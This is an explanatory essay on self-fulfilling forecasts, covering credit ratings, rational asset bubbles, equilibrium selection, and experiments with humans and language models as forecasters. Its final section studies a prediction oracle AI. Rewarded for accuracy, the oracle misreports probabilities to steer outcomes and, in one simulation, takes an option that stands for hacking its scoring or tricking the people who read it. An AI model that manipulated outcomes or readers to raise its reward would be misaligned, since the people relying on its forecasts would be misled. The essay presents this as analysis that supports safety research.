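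*Stress tests* can push agencies the other way. In 2002, Moody's announced that it would check whether firms with rating clauses could survive if those clauses took effect. A firm fails this test if the harsh policy would bankrupt it, even though it might be safe under the lenient one. Manso therefore argues that failing the test is not enough to justify a downgrade.

The owners gain from the lenient policy because they pay less interest. Manso describes the accurate policies as Pareto-ranked, which would mean that moving to a more lenient one makes nobody worse off. His argument shows that the total is larger, but lenders may still lose. Take the firm with average earnings of 50, and suppose that default destroys all of that year's earnings:

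| | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income of owners | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| Expected income of lenders | 9 | 21 |
| Expected loss in default | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The high rating saves 4 in total, but it also moves 12 from lenders to owners. Lenders who expect leniency can ask for more interest at the start. Herpfer and Maturana find some evidence that banks do this, charging the same borrower a higher initial rate when a loan's interest rises more steeply with downgrades. Investors who buy these loans later get less of this extra return, so they may bear more of the cost.

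The wording of a loan contract can also determine which rating policy survives, perhaps without anyone intending it. Manso considers two agencies that each try to be more accurate than the other. Suppose both give the firm in the table a high rating, and interest depends on the lower of the two ratings. If one agency switches to a low rating, interest rises to 30 and the default probability to 30 per cent, which makes that agency right and its rival wrong. Only the harsh policy survives this competition. If interest depends on the higher rating, an agency can instead make itself right by switching from low to high, so only the lenient policy survives. In a sample of 50 contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average.

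### Does this excuse flattering ratings?

An agency that may consider the consequences of its ratings has an excuse to please the firms that pay it. Manso's rule limits this excuse by requiring the lenient rating to be accurate. A high rating means that the default probability is below 20 per cent. A firm with average earnings of 50 qualifies, because its default probability under the high rating is 10 per cent. At average earnings of 35, a high rating would cut the probability from 45 to 25 per cent, but the rule doesn't allow it because 25 per cent is still above the limit. An agency that put the firm's survival first would give the high rating anyway and mislead investors.

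The limit works only if the agency is right about how the firm's costs respond. Suppose it gives a high rating to the firm with average earnings of 50, expecting lenders to charge interest of 10, but they distrust the rating and charge 25. The default probability is then 25 per cent, and the rating is wrong. Even an honest agency might take a long time to notice, because among 100 such firms it would see about 25 defaults instead of at most 20, and chance could easily account for the difference.

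Too many defaults eventually reveal that a rating was too lenient. But where a lenient and a harsh rating would both be accurate, defaults never reveal that the harsh one was needless, because it makes itself true, as the low survival predictions did for patients denied radiotherapy. It is therefore worth looking for an accurate lenient rating before settling on a harsh one, though there may not be one.

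The model also takes the firm's cash flow as given. Manso acknowledges that a harsh policy could be better if owners can change the cash flow through their investments. Goldstein and Huang (2020) model such a case in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*. In their model, inflated ratings can reduce efficiency by letting more weak firms "gamble for resurrection", that is, take risky projects in the hope of rescuing themselves. The laboratory evidence is more favourable. In *Credit Ratings and Investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025) compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency whose ratings might be inflated. Having a rating had both good and bad effects on the allocation of capital, but the overall effect was positive.

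### What ratings do to borrowers

The best evidence that ratings affect funding comes from rating changes that did not reflect any change in the firm. In 2004, the Banque de France, the French central bank, divided its rating classes more finely. It explains that the underlying financial information stayed the same, but some firms moved from 3 to 3+ or 3++ while others remained at 3. Cahn, Girotti and Salvadè (2018), in *External Credit Ratings and Bank Lending*, found that firms whose new rating was a positive surprise got more and cheaper bank credit, particularly from lenders that had known less about them, and invested more. Lenders did learn from the new grades which firms were stronger, so this is evidence that ratings matter, but not that they are self-fulfilling.

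*Managing for Ratings* reports a similar result for a recalibration by S&P that was unrelated to firms' fundamentals. Upgraded firms paid lower yields on their debt, issued more debt relative to equity and invested more.

Evidence that ratings cause defaults is weaker. Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, used corporate ratings from the three largest agencies between 1990 and 2011. They compared downgraded firms with firms that had looked equally likely to be downgraded, and also used a statistical model that allows for hidden factors behind both downgrades and defaults. They estimate that a fall from investment grade (BBB− or better) to speculative grade raises the probability of default within a year by at least 3 per cent, and from speculative to highly speculative grade by at least 12 per cent, which appear to be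 percentage points. But they acknowledge that agencies also see private information. If an agency downgrades a firm because its managers have privately revealed a crisis, a comparison based on public data will make the downgrade look like the cause of the default.

Herpfer and Maturana provide the most direct evidence on flattery. They studied 1,988 loans, made to 510 firms between 2000 and 2016, whose interest rates depended only on credit ratings. The cost of a downgrade depends on the firm's current rating and the loan's pricing schedule. Disney, for example, would have paid nothing extra for falling from A+ to A. When the next downgrade would have cost a firm about 0.12 percentage points more, agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade it in a given quarter, a 26 per cent reduction from the average of 2.6 per cent. The estimate roughly doubled when they compared only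 different times within the same loan.

Agencies following Manso's rule could also show this reluctance, because they would avoid downgrades that would make themselves true. Other findings fit flattery better. Agencies were more reluctant to downgrade clients likely to bring in more revenue, which shouldn't matter if the fee only breaks ties. They were no more reluctant with firms one step above speculative grade, where a downgrade should do the most harm. When commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, the affected firms that agencies downgraded were mostly those a downgrade would hurt little, although the bad news was public.

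A more decisive test is whether firms with the same rating are equally safe, as they should be if the lenient ratings are accurate. Herpfer and Maturana estimated each firm's distance to default, which measures how far its assets exceed its debts relative to how much the assets' value fluctuates. Firms with costlier downgrades were closer to default than others with the same rating, but the difference was statistically significant only when comparing firms in the same industry and year.

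The small interest steps are another reason to doubt that survival explains the reluctance. In Manso's example, a downgrade raises the interest bill by 73 per cent. In these loans, the average one-grade downgrade added 0.137 percentage points to the rate, and 93 per cent of the ratings were investment grade. An increase that small would rarely bankrupt a sound company, so most of these firms probably had only one accurate rating. The exceptions would be firms that also lose other sources of credit when they are downgraded, a cost that the interest schedule doesn't include.

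## An asset price that depends on the expected price

Buyers pay more for a share today if they expect to sell it for more tomorrow, so forecasts of its price help to set its price. Suppose that a share pays a dividend of 5 every year forever, and that savers can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere without risk. Buyers will then pay the amount that would grow, at 5 per cent, into next year's price plus the dividend:

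pₜ = (pₜ₊₁ + 5)/1.05

Here pₜ is this year's price and pₜ₊₁ is the price that everyone expects next year. A constant price of 100 solves the equation, because 105/1.05 is 100. But the share can also cost 110 today if it costs 110.5 next year. The holder then gets a dividend of 5 and a gain of 0.5, which together are 5 per cent of 110. The year after that, the price must be 111.025. In general, for any number b, the path

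pₜ = 100 + b(1.05)ᵗ

solves the equation in every year. A valuation here is a whole path of expected prices, and the reaction map f takes it to the path that results when buyers act on it. Each b gives a fixed point. Nobody on such a path makes a forecasting error or could do better by moving to a savings account.

Negative values of b are easy to exclude. If b is −10, the price starts at 90 and falls below zero in year 48. But owners can always throw a share away, so they can't rationally expect its price to become negative (Diba and Grossman, 1988, *The Theory of Rational Bubbles in Stock Prices*). The lowest self-consistent path is therefore a constant price of 100, and there is no highest one.

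### Dividends and resale

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that today's price equals the present value of the dividends up to some year T plus the present value of the asset's price in year T.

| T | Dividends up to year T | Resale, if today's price is 100 | Resale, if today's price is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 95.2 | 105.2 |
| 10 | 38.6 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| 50 | 91.3 | 8.7 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
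| 200 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The dividends are worth 100 in total, which economists call the share's *fundamental value*. The remaining 10 of the price never turns into dividends, however long the owner waits. *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) defines this remainder as a *rational bubble* and interprets it as the part of the price that people pay only because they expect to resell the share.

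The fundamental value is grounded. If we start by assuming that the share will never have resale value and apply f repeatedly, today's price is 4.76 at the first stage, 9.30 at the second, and rises towards 100 without a bubble ever appearing. Starting from an expected price of 200 in every year also leads to 100, because each application of f shrinks the difference between any two bounded paths by a factor of 1.05. A bubble in the starting path persists only because it grows without limit, so its value is always deferred, like that of the uneaten cake.

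*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* calls a price that rises forever the least plausible form of rational bubble. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson proposed a version that can burst. If a bubble of 10 has a 10 per cent chance of bursting each year, it must grow to 11.67 when it survives, so that its expected value is still 10.5. Such a bubble lasts ten years on average. The event that bursts it may have nothing to do with dividends. Economists call such an event a *sunspot* if it affects prices only because people expect it to.

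Diba and Grossman show that a share with a bubble must have been overvalued since its first day of trading, even if the bubble can burst, and that a burst bubble can't restart. Any surprise in the size of a bubble must average zero, since otherwise buyers would have expected it. If the bubble is zero today, it can't be positive tomorrow, because it can't be negative and so nothing could offset the positive surprise. This rules out many price paths but doesn't determine the price on the first day.

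### Ruling out value that never arrives

The *transversality condition* requires the present value of the price in the distant future to approach zero:

pₜ/(1.05)ᵗ → 0 as t grows

On the path with bubble b, the left side approaches b, so only b = 0 satisfies the condition. *Rational Bubbles* (2024) notes that Paul Samuelson understood in 1958 that the absence of easy profits is not enough to determine an asset's price.

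Diba and Grossman summarise William Brock and Jean Tirole's 1982 argument for the condition. Suppose the market consists of a fixed number of people who plan over an infinite future. An owner who sells at 110 and never buys back gives up dividends worth 100, and so gains 10. Every owner would want to do this, so nobody would hold the share at that price. Danny Quah objected that the argument may not apply to a bubble that is certain to burst eventually, because investors might ignore the case in which it never does.

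A more serious objection is that real markets keep getting new buyers. Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, considers people who live for two periods, saving when young and selling their assets to the next generation when old. Nobody needs to hold a bubble forever, but each generation must be able to afford it. At 5 per cent interest, a bubble grows 131-fold in a century. If the economy grows at 3 per cent, it expands only 19-fold, so the young eventually can't buy the bubble. If it grows at 6 per cent, it expands 339-fold, and the bubble becomes small relative to the economy.

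Tirole compares the growth rate with the interest rate that would prevail in the long run if the economy had neither bubbles nor dividend-paying assets. His result, for an economy with a fixed total of dividends, is:

| Long-run interest rate without bubbles | Self-consistent outcomes |
|---|---|
| Above the growth rate | One, with no bubble |
| Between zero and the growth rate | One for each initial bubble, from zero up to a maximum |
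| Below zero | One, with a bubble |

In the bottom row, the interest rate would be negative without a bubble, so a steady dividend would have an infinite present value. In the middle row, the transversality condition would select the outcome without a bubble, but Tirole proves that only the largest bubble is efficient. Without that bubble, people put so much of their savings into capital that a different allocation would make some generation better off and none worse off.

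Even investors with infinite horizons can rationally hold a bubble if their number keeps growing. Diba and Grossman cite a model by Stephen O'Connell and Stephen Zeldes in which each investor plans to sell to someone else at a finite date. Each investor therefore satisfies their own transversality condition, even though the asset stays overvalued.

Later work has made the conditions more precise. *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) finds that a bubble requires both dividends and interest to be low relative to economic growth. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) finds cases where every initial price in an interval is self-consistent, and says that the equilibrium conditions "characterize but do not select" the price.

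A very small change to the model can then select one equilibrium. In Tirole's model, a legal requirement to hold a tiny amount of an otherwise useless asset selects the path where the bubble stays large. In *Unique Equilibria in Models of Rational Asset Price Bubbles*, Hirano and Toda (2023) get a similar result by giving the asset a dividend that shrinks to nothing relative to income. This removes the bubble-free steady state and leaves a single outcome, much as slight uncertainty can leave a single outcome in some games. As with the small charge and the small discount in reinforcement learning, the result depends on which small change the modeller considers natural.

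### Leaving out variables that matter only because people expect them to

In *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (1981), the economist Bennett McCallum argues that the extra solutions arise because forecasters use variables that the model doesn't need. He proposes using the smallest set of variables that gives a solution for every admissible value of the model's parameters. This rule does not depend on how long people live, and the solution it selects became known as the *minimal-state-variable* solution.

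The share's dividend and the interest rate never change, so a constant is enough to forecast the share's price. If the price is always a, then a = (a + 5)/1.05, so a is 100. A bubble could arise only if forecasters also used the date or last year's price. Neither appears in the pricing equation, so they affect the price only if people expect them to.

Two solutions can use the same variables. In McCallum's example, the money supply responds to last year's price level, and a quadratic equation gives two possible formulas for the effect of that price level on this year's. If the money supply stopped responding, last year's price level would be irrelevant, so its effect should be zero. Only one formula gives zero in that case, and McCallum uses it in all other cases too.

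McCallum also defends rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. Some economists had treated the many solutions as a defect of this assumption. He shows that one can add irrelevant variables to a mechanical forecasting rule just as easily, and with fewer restrictions, because such a rule doesn't have to be correct.

McCallum acknowledges that his rule doesn't follow from people maximising their utility and would be out of place in a study of whether bubbles exist. *Role of the Minimal State Variable Criterion* (McCallum, 2000) presents it partly as a way to classify solutions and partly as the basis for a hypothesis that actual markets are generally free of bubbles. The hypothesis is more useful than the classification for choosing a forecast, but it needs evidence.

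Other economists questioned whether the rule was new. Backus (1985), in *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, argues that it closely resembles the usual requirement that a solution not explode, and that both fail to give a unique bounded solution in the same cases. Scarth, in *A note on non-uniqueness in rational expectations models*, accepts that the procedure often needs extra restrictions on the parameters, but finds that the model's dynamics sometimes justify these restrictions better than McCallum's special cases do.

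### Solutions that people could learn

Another approach is to ask which solutions people would reach by revising their forecasts as new prices come in. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed a test for this called *expectational stability*, or *E-stability*. Evans (2011), in *Adaptive Learning*, explains it as follows. Suppose everyone forecasts with a rule whose parameters are φ. Their behaviour produces prices that follow a rule of the same form, with parameters T(φ). A fixed point of T is E-stable if φ returns to it after a small disturbance when people adjust gradually towards the rule that actually describes prices:

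dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ

Here τ is a notional measure of time. A solution is E-stable when every eigenvalue of the derivative of T at that solution has a real part below 1. With one parameter, this means the slope of T is below 1. Dynamic stability under full revision also requires a slope above −1. For the drivers whose map was 1 − p, full revision never settles, but gradual revision leads to 0.5.

Branch and Evans (2010), in *Learning about Risk and Return*, apply the test to an asset like our share. Suppose people believe that each year's price equals a + c × (last year's price), and that they have to forecast next year's price before they see this year's. Using the rule twice, they expect next year's price to be a(1 + c) + c² × (last year's price). Putting this forecast into the pricing equation gives the rule that prices actually follow:

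T(a, c) = ( (5 + a(1 + c))/1.05 , c²/1.05 )

The equation c = c²/1.05 has two solutions, 0 and 1.05. Since the formula for c doesn't contain a, the eigenvalues are the slopes of the two formulas, each with respect to its own parameter.

| Solution | a | c | Slope in a | Slope in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price of 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Bubble | −5 | 1.05 | 1.952 | 2 |

The constant price passes the test, but the bubble fails it. If people believe that c is 1.04, its actual value is 1.030, and if they believe that it is 1.06, its actual value is 1.070. In both cases the gap from the bubble's value of 1.05 roughly doubles, so people would have to get the bubble's growth exactly right to stay on its path.

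E-stability matters because it predicts the results of ordinary statistical learning. Evans cites a theorem for a simple model in which the current price depends on the forecast of that price with slope α. If people estimate their forecasting rule by least squares from past data, they converge to the self-consistent rule when α is below 1, but have zero probability of converging to it when α is above 1, even though it is the only self-consistent rule.

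However, learning can be extremely slow when the slope is barely below 1, as it is for our share, at 0.952. Suppose everyone starts by expecting a price of 110 and afterwards uses the average of all past prices as the forecast. The first price is then 109.5, which seems to confirm the forecast. After 1,000 years, the forecast is still about 107.

Branch and Evans show that learning can also create bubbles. In their model, traders dislike risk, estimate it from past prices and give more weight to recent data. A run of small shocks makes the asset look safe, so they pay more for it and the price rises. They may then begin to forecast that the price will stay at its last value, which corresponds to c = 1. For our share, that belief would produce an actual c of 0.952, so it is nearly self-fulfilling. As a bubble grows, traders' estimates of risk rise too, until demand falls and the price crashes.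 If traders had rational expectations, the price in this model would be between 6.6 and 10.8 more than 99 per cent of the time. In one simulation with learning, it was in that range less than 40 per cent of the time.

People may also add their own judgement to forecasts learned from data. Bullard, Evans and Honkapohja (2005), in *Near-Rational Exuberance*, show that self-fulfilling fluctuations can then arise in a simple asset-pricing model.

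### Where the rules disagree

All three rules select a price of 100 for the share, but they give different answers in other models. Hirano and Toda describe an economy in which the young save a fixed fraction of their income and can save only by buying one asset from the old. Suppose they save half, their income starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a period, and the asset pays a dividend of 1. The only possible price is then half of their income, which is 50 at first and 51.5 in the next period. At the resulting interest rates, the dividends are worth only about 24, so about 26 of the initial price is a bubble.

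The transversality condition rules out this price, although it is the only one available. McCallum's rule allows it because the price depends only on current income. The price is also E-stable, because the young save the same amount whatever they expect, so their forecasts do not affect it. A bubble, as Hirano and Toda define it, is therefore not always a self-fulfilling belief.

In a model by John Taylor that McCallum discusses, this year's price level may depend on last year's with a coefficient of 1 + δ. If δ is between −2 and 0, the effect dies out over time, so excluding explosive paths still leaves infinitely many solutions. McCallum's rule selects the one in which last year's price level has no effect. Kollmann (2020), in *Rational Bubbles in Non-Linear Business Cycle Models*, also finds bubbles that stay within bounds, but in his models a transversality condition on capital rules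 them out. In another of McCallum's examples, prices adjust slowly to the money supply, and McCallum's own solution explodes for some reasonable speeds of adjustment.

E-stability sometimes keeps solutions that McCallum's rule excludes. Evans lists several models in which people can learn to follow a sunspot, including some where the central bank sets interest rates according to expected inflation. E-stability may also leave more than one solution, as in the bank-run example, where it keeps both 0.1 and 0.9. In other cases it is more selective, and McCallum later suggested that having several non-explosive solutions may not matter in practice if people can learn only one.

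### What people do in the laboratory

In a *learning-to-forecast* experiment, participants only predict prices. A computer makes the trades that would follow from their predictions and calculates the resulting price. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, recruited 78 participants in Amsterdam, put them in 13 markets of six and paid them according to their accuracy. The markets were of two types:

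positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21)(average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21)(average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

The positive type represents an asset, which buyers want more when they expect a higher price. The negative type represents a crop, which farmers grow more of when they expect a higher price, which pushes the price down. Apart from the shocks, 60 is the only self-consistent price in both types, and it is E-stable in both. The slope of 20/21, or 0.952, is the same as for our share.

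In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), Heemeijer and colleagues report that prices converged quickly to their equilibrium value under negative feedback, but that large fluctuations and persistent deviations were likely under positive feedback. The size of the forecasting errors helps to explain the difference. If everyone predicts 70, the price is about 69.5 in a positive market and 50.5 in a negative one. Participants in the negative market learn at once that they were wrong, while those in the positive market seem to have been nearly right. Hommes (2013) argues in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* that such nearly correct forecasts are important in real markets with positive feedback.

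This experiment tests whether people find the only correct forecast, so it cannot show which they would choose if there were several. An earlier experiment by Cars Hommes and co-authors, published in 2008, is closer to our share, because the current price depended on forecasts of the next one. Groups of six participants forecast prices for about 50 periods, with a price cap of 1,000, and large bubbles often formed. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that rational bubbles match these results poorly. A rational bubble stops moving once it reaches the cap, whereas prices in the human markets kept fluctuating. Choosing the size of the rational bubble to match one feature of the human data made other features fit worse. People therefore left the fundamental price without settling on any of the other self-consistent paths.

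An error in the forecast price also affects today's price less when buyers forecast further ahead. If buyers of our share forecast its price one year ahead, a forecast that is 10 too high raises today's price by 9.5. If they forecast ten years ahead, the same error raises it by only 6.1, because they discount it over more years. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues derived a similar effect in theory and tested it in the laboratory, where prices were also less stable when horizons were short.

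*Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility* (Marimon, Sunder and Spear, 1992) tested whether people would follow a sunspot in experimental economies with overlapping generations. In theory, prices in these economies could cycle purely because people expected them to, and some learning rules would lead people to such a cycle. Participants produced cycles driven by expectations, but only after real shocks had made prices cycle. An economy's history may therefore determine which solution it reaches. None of the three rules takes history into account, except that learning has to start from some initial belief.

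### Language models as forecasters

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) describes repeating these experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 making the forecasts instead of people. When the models could see at least three past periods and their answers had enough random variation, prices differed between the two types of feedback much as they do in human markets. They oscillated and converged rapidly under negative feedback, and approached equilibrium more slowly under positive feedback. The models' strategies varied less than people's.

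*Machine Spirits* used newer models in the 2008 asset market. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash settled at or very near the fundamental price, whereas Qwen3-14B formed large speculative bubbles. In the markets with bubbles, few agents mentioned the fundamental price, and many extrapolated past price rises aggressively. Qwen3-14B matched the human results imperfectly, but better than any rational-expectations solution did.

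Related experiments also give mixed results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic studies of herding in investment and found that language models relied more on their private information and less on market trends than people do. The paper suggests that this could mean fewer bubbles. But *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models, like people, extrapolate too much from past stock returns, and that this is hard to eliminate.

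The information the models had may explain this. An agent that knows the dividend and the interest rate can calculate a fundamental price, and if every agent does so, they will all forecast the same number. A history of returns doesn't give them a shared number to forecast, so they may rely on the trend instead.

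## An oracle rewarded for accuracy

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Researchers proposed oracles because a system that makes forecasts and pursues no goals of its own might be safer than one that acts in the world. The obvious way to train an oracle is to reward it for accuracy. But if people act on its answers, the reward also depends on what they do, and an oracle that can predict its own influence may get more reward by using its answers to change the outcome than by just predicting it.

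### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule pays S(p, i) when the forecast is p and outcome i happens. S(p, q) is the expected payment when the true probabilities are q. The rule is strictly proper if, for any fixed q, reporting q earns more on average than any other report. The *quadratic score* is an example:

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of the outcome that happened. With two outcomes, the score equals 1 minus twice the squared error. A forecast of 0.9 for a bank run scores 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't.

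If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the true one, q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when q is ½. A forecaster without influence can't change the second term, so it does best by reporting q. When q = f(p), the forecaster can reduce both terms through its choice of p.

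### Why honesty doesn't pay

Suppose an oracle announces 0.9 on the bank-run map, which is correct. Raising the announcement to 0.91 makes the true chance 0.906. The forecast is then slightly wrong, which adds about 0.00001 to the expected squared error. But a run has also become more certain, which lowers the second term from 0.090 to 0.085. Near a fixed point, the error added by a small misreport is proportional to its square, while the gain in predictability is proportional to the misreport itself, so some misreport nearly always lowers the expected squared error.

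Here is the quadratic score for several announcements. (The figures come from combining the score with the bank map, not from a published table.)

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The two honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9, get the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail. An oracle that maximises its score, however, announces that a run is certain, although the true chance is then 94.6 per cent. The best low announcement, about 0.03, scores less because f is nearly flat close to zero, so announcing a lower chance hardly reassures depositors any further.

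The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and developers use an equivalent measure to train language models. The penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. The best announcement under this score is about 0.97, when the true chance is about 0.94, so the oracle still exaggerates, though by less.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. They start from a theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, which implies that under any such rule the expected score for an honest report, G(p) = S(p, p), is strictly convex in p. With two outcomes, the graph of G curves upwards, so for any honest report strictly between 0 and 1, some other honest report has a higher expected score.

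Now take any forecast p\* strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose the public makes every forecast come true, so f(p) = p. Some other forecast p′ then earns more than p\*. Next, pull the map slightly towards p\*, so that f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp\* for a small α. By Banach's theorem, p\* is then the only fixed point. But a small α changes the score for p′ only slightly, so p′ still earns more than p\*.

For example, let p\* be 0.6 and α be 0.1. The only honest forecast is 0.6, which scores 0.52. Announcing 1 makes the true chance 0.96 and scores 0.92.

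Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the reaction map is a smooth function drawn at random, there is zero probability that any forecast short of certainty is both honest and best-scoring. Such a forecast can be both only in special cases, such as a fixed point at exactly ½ under the quadratic score, or a fixed point where a small change in the forecast has no effect.

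### How wrong the forecast can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond and on the scoring rule. Let L be the most that the true probabilities can change per unit of change in the forecast, let M be the steepest slope of G, and let γ be its least curvature. The best-scoring forecast then satisfies

distance from p to f(p) ≤ LM/γ

A steep G increases the reward for making the outcome more predictable, while a strongly curved G increases the penalty for misreporting. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the error in the announced probability is at most L/2.

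This bound can be exact. Suppose f has a constant slope of 0.25 and its fixed point is 5/6. The best announcement is 1, which makes the true chance 0.875, so the error is 0.125, or half the slope. In simulations with straight-line maps, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst-case error matched the bound for slopes up to ½. For steeper slopes, the error fell, because the map comes close to making every forecast true and an announcement can't go beyond 0 or 1.

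An oracle can have a large influence even when its error is small. In one of their constructions, f rises from 0.024 with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and is flat after that. The only honest forecast is 0.8. Under the quadratic score, the best announcement is 0, and the event then happens 2.4 per cent of the time. Anyone who checked the oracle's record would find it accurate to within three percentage points, but could not tell from the record that the honest forecast was 80 per cent.

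With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Let the expected score for an honest forecast be e^(Kp), where p is the announced probability of a run and K is a large constant. The slope and curvature grow together, and the error is at most L/K. On the bank-run map with K = 100, the best announcement is about 0.915 and the true chance of a run is about 0.909.

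Under this rule, however, accuracy matters far more for some probabilities than for others. With K = 100, the rule penalizes a small mistake about 17 million times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI system trained this way might learn almost nothing about events with a probability near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks.

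With three outcomes, no scoring rule can give the same guarantee. Suppose a bank might survive, fail or be taken over. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and we can picture G as the height of a surface above it, with lines of equal height like the contours on a map. With two outcomes, every change to the forecast goes uphill or downhill, but with three the oracle can also move its forecast sideways along a contour. For any scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a public that responds to sideways movement by shifting the outcome probabilities uphill. The misreport lowers the oracle's expected score only slightly, because it runs almost at right angles to the slope, and the uphill shift raises the score by more.

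This proof shows that some error is unavoidable, but the error is small, about 0.013 times L when L is small. The proof therefore rules out a perfect remedy but doesn't show that large errors are inevitable. To study more ordinary cases, the same researchers simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction maps and computed the best-scoring forecast for all but 52, which they abandoned because the computation took more than two minutes.

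In the remaining 948 runs, the average distance between forecast and truth was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast gave the five outcomes very unequal probabilities, and this mattered more than how strongly the map responded. Random linear maps are convenient but may not resemble any real public, so the average is only a rough guide to what an actual oracle would do.

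### Which honest forecast the score favours

Even if we could force an oracle to report only fixed points, a scoring rule would still rank them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a fixed point that is a weighted average of others never has the highest score. On the bank-run map, this rules out 0.6. With two outcomes, the top score always goes to the lowest or the highest fixed point, or to both if they tie.

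The quadratic score treats the two outcomes alike, so it favours whichever fixed point is further from ½. If the honest forecasts were 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, the oracle would score higher by bringing about the run. The same fault made accuracy favour the hospital model under which more patients died.

The designer can change the ranking without giving up strict propriety, for example by adding a bonus of 0.1 to the quadratic score whenever the bank survives. A forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus, so its honest report is still the only one that maximizes its expected score. For an oracle with influence, the honest forecast of 0.1 now scores 0.91 and the honest forecast of 0.9 scores 0.83. The bonus also changes the best announcement overall, from 1 to about 0.03.

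A strictly proper rule can therefore contain any preference about what happens, and the usual test for a good scoring rule won't detect it. The exponential rule is an extreme case. With K = 100, honest reporting earns more than 10³⁴ times as much at 0.9 as at 0.1. If the designer had applied the same formula to the probability of survival, the oracle would have favoured 0.1 just as strongly. So although the rule nearly eliminates the error, whether the oracle favours the bank's failure or its survival depends on what looks like a choice of notation.

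### Training that holds the outcome fixed

So far, the oracle has chosen its forecast by considering what each possible forecast would cause. Ordinary training needn't produce an oracle that does this. In a typical procedure, the model makes a forecast, an outcome occurs, and the procedure adjusts the model so that its forecast would have scored slightly better on that outcome. The calculation treats the outcome as given, even if the forecast helped to cause it.

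For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the average adjustment is proportional to

4(f(p) − p)

This is zero only at a fixed point. If the calculation accounted for the oracle's influence, it would include a second term, (4p − 2) times the slope of f. At 0.9 on the bank map, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.02. The ordinary procedure would therefore leave a forecast of 0.9 unchanged, while including the second term would push it up towards 1.

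Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as a game. One player chooses a forecast p to match a belief q, and the other chooses the belief q to match f(p). If they move at the same time, neither has a reason to change their choice if and only if p is a fixed point. If the first player moves first and anticipates the second player's response, they choose the best-scoring forecast. The simultaneous version describes an oracle that tries to match its own model of the world without planning how its answer will change that world.

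The same idea applies to a prediction market in which many traders submit forecasts and the public reads the average, weighted by capital. A trader with 1 per cent of the capital can barely move the average, so the bound on the trader's error is a hundredth of what it would be for a single oracle. If every trader has a small share of the capital, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

None of this determines which fixed point results. That still depends on the starting forecast, as it did for the newspaper's revisions.

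A simulation shows how poor the result can be. An oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome is then random, with mean f(x). The function f has two fixed points, −2 and 4. An honest forecast has an average squared error of 1 at −2 but 16 at 4, because outcomes vary much more there. The oracle's first prediction is random, and each later one is the average of the outcomes so far.

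In 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, 69.3 per cent settled at 4. The other 30.7 per cent got stuck at the lower limit of −5, where the average outcome is −8 and the average squared error is 9. None settled at −2, the more accurate of the two honest forecasts, because f has a slope of 2 there, which makes small errors grow. Since 70 per cent of the possible starting numbers are above −2, the first guess explains nearly all of the split.

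In a second version, the oracle tried each whole number from −5 to 5 and kept the one with the lowest average error. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of runs and −3 in the rest. A forecast of −3 is false because it leads to an outcome of −4, but that outcome is perfectly predictable, so the two forecasts tie. A third version could choose from 101 values. It found an answer at 2.5, which the programmer had included to represent hacking the system or tricking the people who read the forecast, and announced it from then on with no error.

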